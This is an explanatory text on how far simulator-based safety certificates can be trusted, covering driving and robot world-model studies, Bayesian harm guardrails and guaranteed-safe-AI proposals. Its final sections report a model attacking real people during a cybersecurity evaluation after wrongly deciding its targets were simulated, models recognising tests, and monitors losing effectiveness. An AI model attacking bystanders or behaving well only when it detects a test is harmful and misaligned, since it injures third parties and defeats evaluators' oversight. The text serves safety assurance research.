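Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did use a real vehicle, a small car on indoor tracks. They tested an end-to-end system, which is a neural network that steers directly from camera images, and a modular system, which detects obstacles with a depth sensor and then plans a path. The table gives the number of failed runs.

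| System and track | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects added to real sensor data | Real car and real obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, difficult track | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, difficult track | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

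The simulation made the end-to-end system look hopeless on a track where the real car never failed, and perfect in a room where the real car always failed. The numbers of runs are small, but the first row shows why agreement between tests can mislead. The first two set-ups agreed on every run, and both were wrong because they used the same simulated camera images, even though the second used a real car.

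The modular system failed for a similar reason. Its simulated sensor was too clean to reproduce the real sensor's errors. When the researchers gave the system the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality.

Whether a simulator is good enough therefore depends on what the engineer is testing. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that a simulator may be adequate for testing how a car plans its route but not how it perceives the road. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) proposes a rule for comparing the parts of real and simulated images that decide a perception system's output. Engineers can reject the simulation evidence if these parts differ, but a match removes only one concern and does not establish safety.

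### Robot policies in learned video models

A video world model generates the images that a robot's camera would record after given actions. A person or another model then judges from the video whether the robot succeeded. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, describes two common measures of how well the results match reality. Pearson correlation is high when policies that do well in reality also do well in the world model. Rank violation penalises pairs of policies that the world model puts in the wrong order.

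The correlations can be high. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compares six robot policies over 540 evaluations and reports a correlation of 0.983 with real success rates. The world model received each policy's sequence of actions, so the test did not show how a policy would react to the generated images. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.877, based on 20 real and 50 simulated trials per policy.

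A high correlation between simulated and real success rates helps an engineer choose between policies, but a certificate depends on the actual success rate. If a world model overestimated every policy's success rate by ten percentage points, the correlation would be perfect, yet a policy that succeeds 85% of the time would appear to meet a 95% threshold.

Errors in this direction are common. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both world models tested made tasks easier for the policies than they were on the real robot, though the comparison used only five real trials per policy and task. *DreamTrue* (2026) identifies one cause, which is that the world model generates a video of a successful grasp when the robot fails to grasp the object. A line fitted to the baseline model's results predicts that a policy that never succeeds would appear to succeed about 9% of the time. Further training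 reduced the average error in the success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. These errors were measured against a conventional simulator, so errors relative to real robots may differ.

Even the ranking of policies can depend on a technical setting. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) describes a test of three robot policies on 17 tasks in five world models. When the models generated video in only two sampling steps, some ranked two of the policies in the wrong order. The models whose representations capture change over time ranked them correctly.

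*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that its world model imitated the robot arm's movements well and preserved the ranking of policies, but had difficulty simulating realistic interaction with objects. A model that agrees well with reality on familiar policies may also be less accurate on a new one. The new policy may reach states that the earlier ones never visited, or exploit an error in the model, as *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out.

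### Where the list comes from and what it can miss

None of the algorithms for finding or checking a policy can tell whether the true environment is on the list. That depends on how somebody built it:

| How the list is built | What differs between the models | What every model may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask several experts | Beliefs about how the system works | A hazard that none of the experts knows about |
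| Vary parameters, such as friction | Numbers in the same equations | Effects that the equations leave out |
| Retrain a network several times | Predictions that the data do not settle | Anything absent from the shared data |

Suppose a company simulates a warehouse robot at ten levels of floor friction, from dry to very slippery, with the same friction everywhere in each simulator. The range includes both dry and slippery floors, but no simulator has a dry floor with one patch of oil. On that floor, the robot could learn from the first few metres that it can brake late, then slide into a shelf when it reaches the oil.

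Training several networks on the same data has a similar weakness. Engineers often do this from different random starting points and treat disagreement between the networks as a sign of uncertainty. Disagreement can show where the data allow different predictions, but if the data contain no wet floors, all the networks may predict normal grip on a wet floor. *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) defines the risk of a learned model as its average error over the situations it will meet in use. This risk is high when those situations are rare in the training data, as dangerous ones often are.

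A shared cause of error greatly reduces the value of adding models. Suppose each of five networks has a 10% chance of missing some hazard. If they err independently, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. But if half of each network's 10% comes from a gap in the shared data, the chance that all of them miss it is at least 5%, however many networks the engineer trains.

It is therefore better to add models that break an assumption the others share, for instance by using a different physics engine, other sensor data, or friction that varies across the floor. Each added model can double the time bound for finding a policy, but a finished policy needs only one more check. The engineer can also leave out each simulator in turn, find a policy for the others, and test it in the one left out. A failure means the shorter list was too narrow. Passing every test is only weak evidence if the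 simulators differ little from one another.

The most direct evidence comes from real-world tests of scenarios that the policy has passed in every simulator. The run counts for simulators apply here too, so 299 real trials without a failure rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, if the trials are a random sample of the conditions the agent will meet. The guarantees for sampled environments also require a random sample, so they don't apply to three simulators used because a company happens to own them.

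### Bounding harm over every plausible model

The 2024 paper *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, proposes a way to use a very wide list of models without requiring safety in every one. Just before the agent takes each action, a guardrail estimates the probability of harm under every hypothesis about the world that is still plausible, and blocks the action if the highest estimate exceeds a limit.

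The following version simplifies their rule slightly. Let $b_0(i)$ be the prior probability of model $i$ and $b_t(i)$ its probability after $t$ observations. The plausible models are

$$C_t = \{\, i : b_t(i) \ge \alpha \,\}.$$

Let $H_i(a)$ be the probability that action $a$ causes harm in model $i$, given the history so far. If model $i^*$ is true and $\alpha \le \delta\, b_0(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

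$$H_{i^*}(a) \;\le\; \max_{i \in C_t} H_i(a)$$

for every action and at every time.

The inequality holds whenever the true model is in $C_t$, so it is enough to show that the guardrail is unlikely ever to drop it. When model $i^*$ generates the observations, Bayes' rule implies that the expected value of $1/b_t(i^*)$ never rises. Ville's inequality states that a non-negative quantity with this property reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value with probability at most $\delta$. The chance that the true model's posterior probability ever falls below $\delta\, b_0(i^*)$ is therefore at most $\delta$. The observations need not be independent, so the agent may choose its actions based on past observations.

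For the three pumps and the probe that is right 90% of the time, an even prior and $\delta = 1\%$ give $\alpha = 1/300$. After two red readings, models 2 and 3 each have probability 1/83. Both are still plausible, and each pump is certain to crash in one of the three models, so the guardrail blocks all three pumps. After a third red reading, models 2 and 3 each have probability 1/731. The guardrail drops both models and allows the agent to start pump 2 or pump 3.

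For independent observations, Bengio and co-authors also prove a version that needs only one hypothesis, the one with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. Once there is enough data for the true hypothesis to be the most probable, this cautious hypothesis predicts at least as much harm as the true one. The engineer cannot determine from the theorem when there is enough data.

Both versions assume that the true model is on the list and has a positive prior probability. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant had already questioned this kind of assumption in their 2019 essay *Embedded Agency*. A real agent is part of its environment and smaller than it, so it cannot store a complete and exact model of that environment. If the assumption is false, applying Bayes' rule won't reveal it, because the probabilities of the listed models always add up to 1, even when every model is wrong.

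The agent can also be too cautious. To choose $\alpha$, the engineer needs a lower limit on the prior probability of the true model. If that limit is one in a million and $\delta$ is 1%, $\alpha$ is one in 100 million, and up to 100 million models can be plausible at once. If, for each available action, at least one of them predicts disaster, the agent can do nothing. Bengio and co-authors list excessive caution among the open problems, along with the computation needed to calculate the probabilities and to search for the most cautious hypothesis.

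The guarantee also covers only single actions. Small risks add up over a run, so the risk limit for each action has to account for the run's length.

### The world model in "guaranteed safe AI"

Bengio also co-authored *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper led by David Dalrymple and Joar Skalse. It proposes that an AI system should come with a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification in that model or bounds the probability that it does not. A certificate for a list of candidate models fits this scheme, with the list as the world model.

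The paper ranks world models by how much assurance they provide. Trained black-box simulators rank near the bottom, models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws rank higher still. By this standard, "safe in all our simulators" is a weak claim if the simulators are neural networks that nobody can inspect.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objected that a proof applies to a model and not to the physical world. He argued that nobody can model complex systems such as the human body accurately enough, or measure their starting conditions in enough detail, to obtain strong guarantees about the threats that matter most.

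Nora Ammann, another co-author of the proposal, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the approach aims for quantified guarantees under stated assumptions rather than certainty. The model also need not predict everything. It can allow for more outcomes than are possible in reality, just as a modeller can include every doubtful transition when checking safety. This answer works best for narrow tasks, because in an open environment a model that allows for everything that might happen may leave no policy that passes the safety check.

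Work on the proposal has continued through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple led at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build an AI system which estimates probabilities without pursuing goals of its own and could act as a guardrail for other systems. But Zou (2026) observes in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that the world models in common use are good at prediction but still usually leave operating assumptions, limits on uncertainty and safety constraints outside the model. For instance, a model may have learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility but be unable to show whether a particular car remains safe as visibility gets worse.

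### Policies that behave differently outside the simulators

A policy that reacts to its history can make an incomplete list of simulators much more dangerous. If two policies take the same actions after every history that is possible in at least one simulator, they get the same results in every simulator. The certificate therefore does not restrict what the policy does after a history that can occur only in reality.

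The policy can also detect a difference between the simulators and the real plant when the same histories are possible in all of them. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time in all three pump simulators but only 70% of the time in the real plant, where pump 1 is faulty. A policy takes 100 readings and counts how many show the less frequent colour. If the count is below 20, it starts pump 2 when most readings were red and pump 1 when most were green. If the count is 20 or more, it starts pump 1 regardless of which colour was more frequent.

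In the simulators, the count reaches 20 about 0.2% of the time, so the policy succeeds at least 99.8% of the time in each. In the real plant, the count reaches 20 about 99% of the time, and the policy then starts the faulty pump. A policy that takes one reading and acts on it would fail in the real plant 30% of the time.

Such a policy can arise without anyone designing it. Training in the simulators gives almost no feedback on what the agent does when the count is 20 or more, so its behaviour there may be arbitrary. An engineer can use the same count as an alarm by making the agent stop and call a person whenever its observations fit none of the listed models. In this example, the alarm would catch the problem 99% of the time and go off falsely in about one run in 500. It would not help if the real plant differed from the simulators only at the moment when a pump starts.

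Differences between a simulator and reality can change a policy's result by at most the sum of the simulator's errors over the run, even if the policy has memory. A policy therefore cannot exploit those differences if the simulator is close enough to reality. The probe simulators misplace about 20% of the probability at each reading, so this bound is useless for 100 readings.

Language models can react similarly to signs of a test, and they may also misjudge them. During a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the evaluation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). As in the original incident, the model often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently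 attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

In this case, the simulations reproduced the real misbehaviour. Good behaviour in a simulated test is harder to interpret, since the model may behave well because it has recognised the test. Monitoring the model in use may not resolve this either. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in tests before deployment, several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening.

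Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. Anthropic's audit of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, looked for signs inside the model that it was treating the situation as a test, and linked them to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic for not reporting how large the effect on the model's behaviour was, or whether the behaviour became better or worse. Without this information, a reader cannot tell how much to discount the test results.

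### A checklist for the reader of a certificate

A certified limit on the probability of failure depends on the simulator being accurate and on the assumed operating conditions being right. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* argues that such a limit is still valuable if its assumptions are explicit, so that others can examine and challenge them. The reader should therefore ask for the following details:

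| Part of the claim | What to ask | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The models | How do the simulators differ, and which code, sensor models and data do they share? | They differ only in a few parameters or random seeds |
| The guarantee | Does it hold with probability 1 or above a threshold, in every simulator or on average, and for how many steps? | It gives only an average, or has no time limit although the runs were short |
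| The policy class | Does the policy have memory, could it recognise a test, and is it exactly the policy in use? | Somebody has retrained or updated the policy since the test |
| The method | Did the engineer prove the result, compute it from known probabilities or estimate it from runs? | "We found no failures" comes without a number of runs or a confidence level |
| The width of the list | How often did the policy fail in reality after passing in every simulator, and what happens if observations fit none of the models? | The only evidence is that the simulators agree with each other or rank policies correctly |
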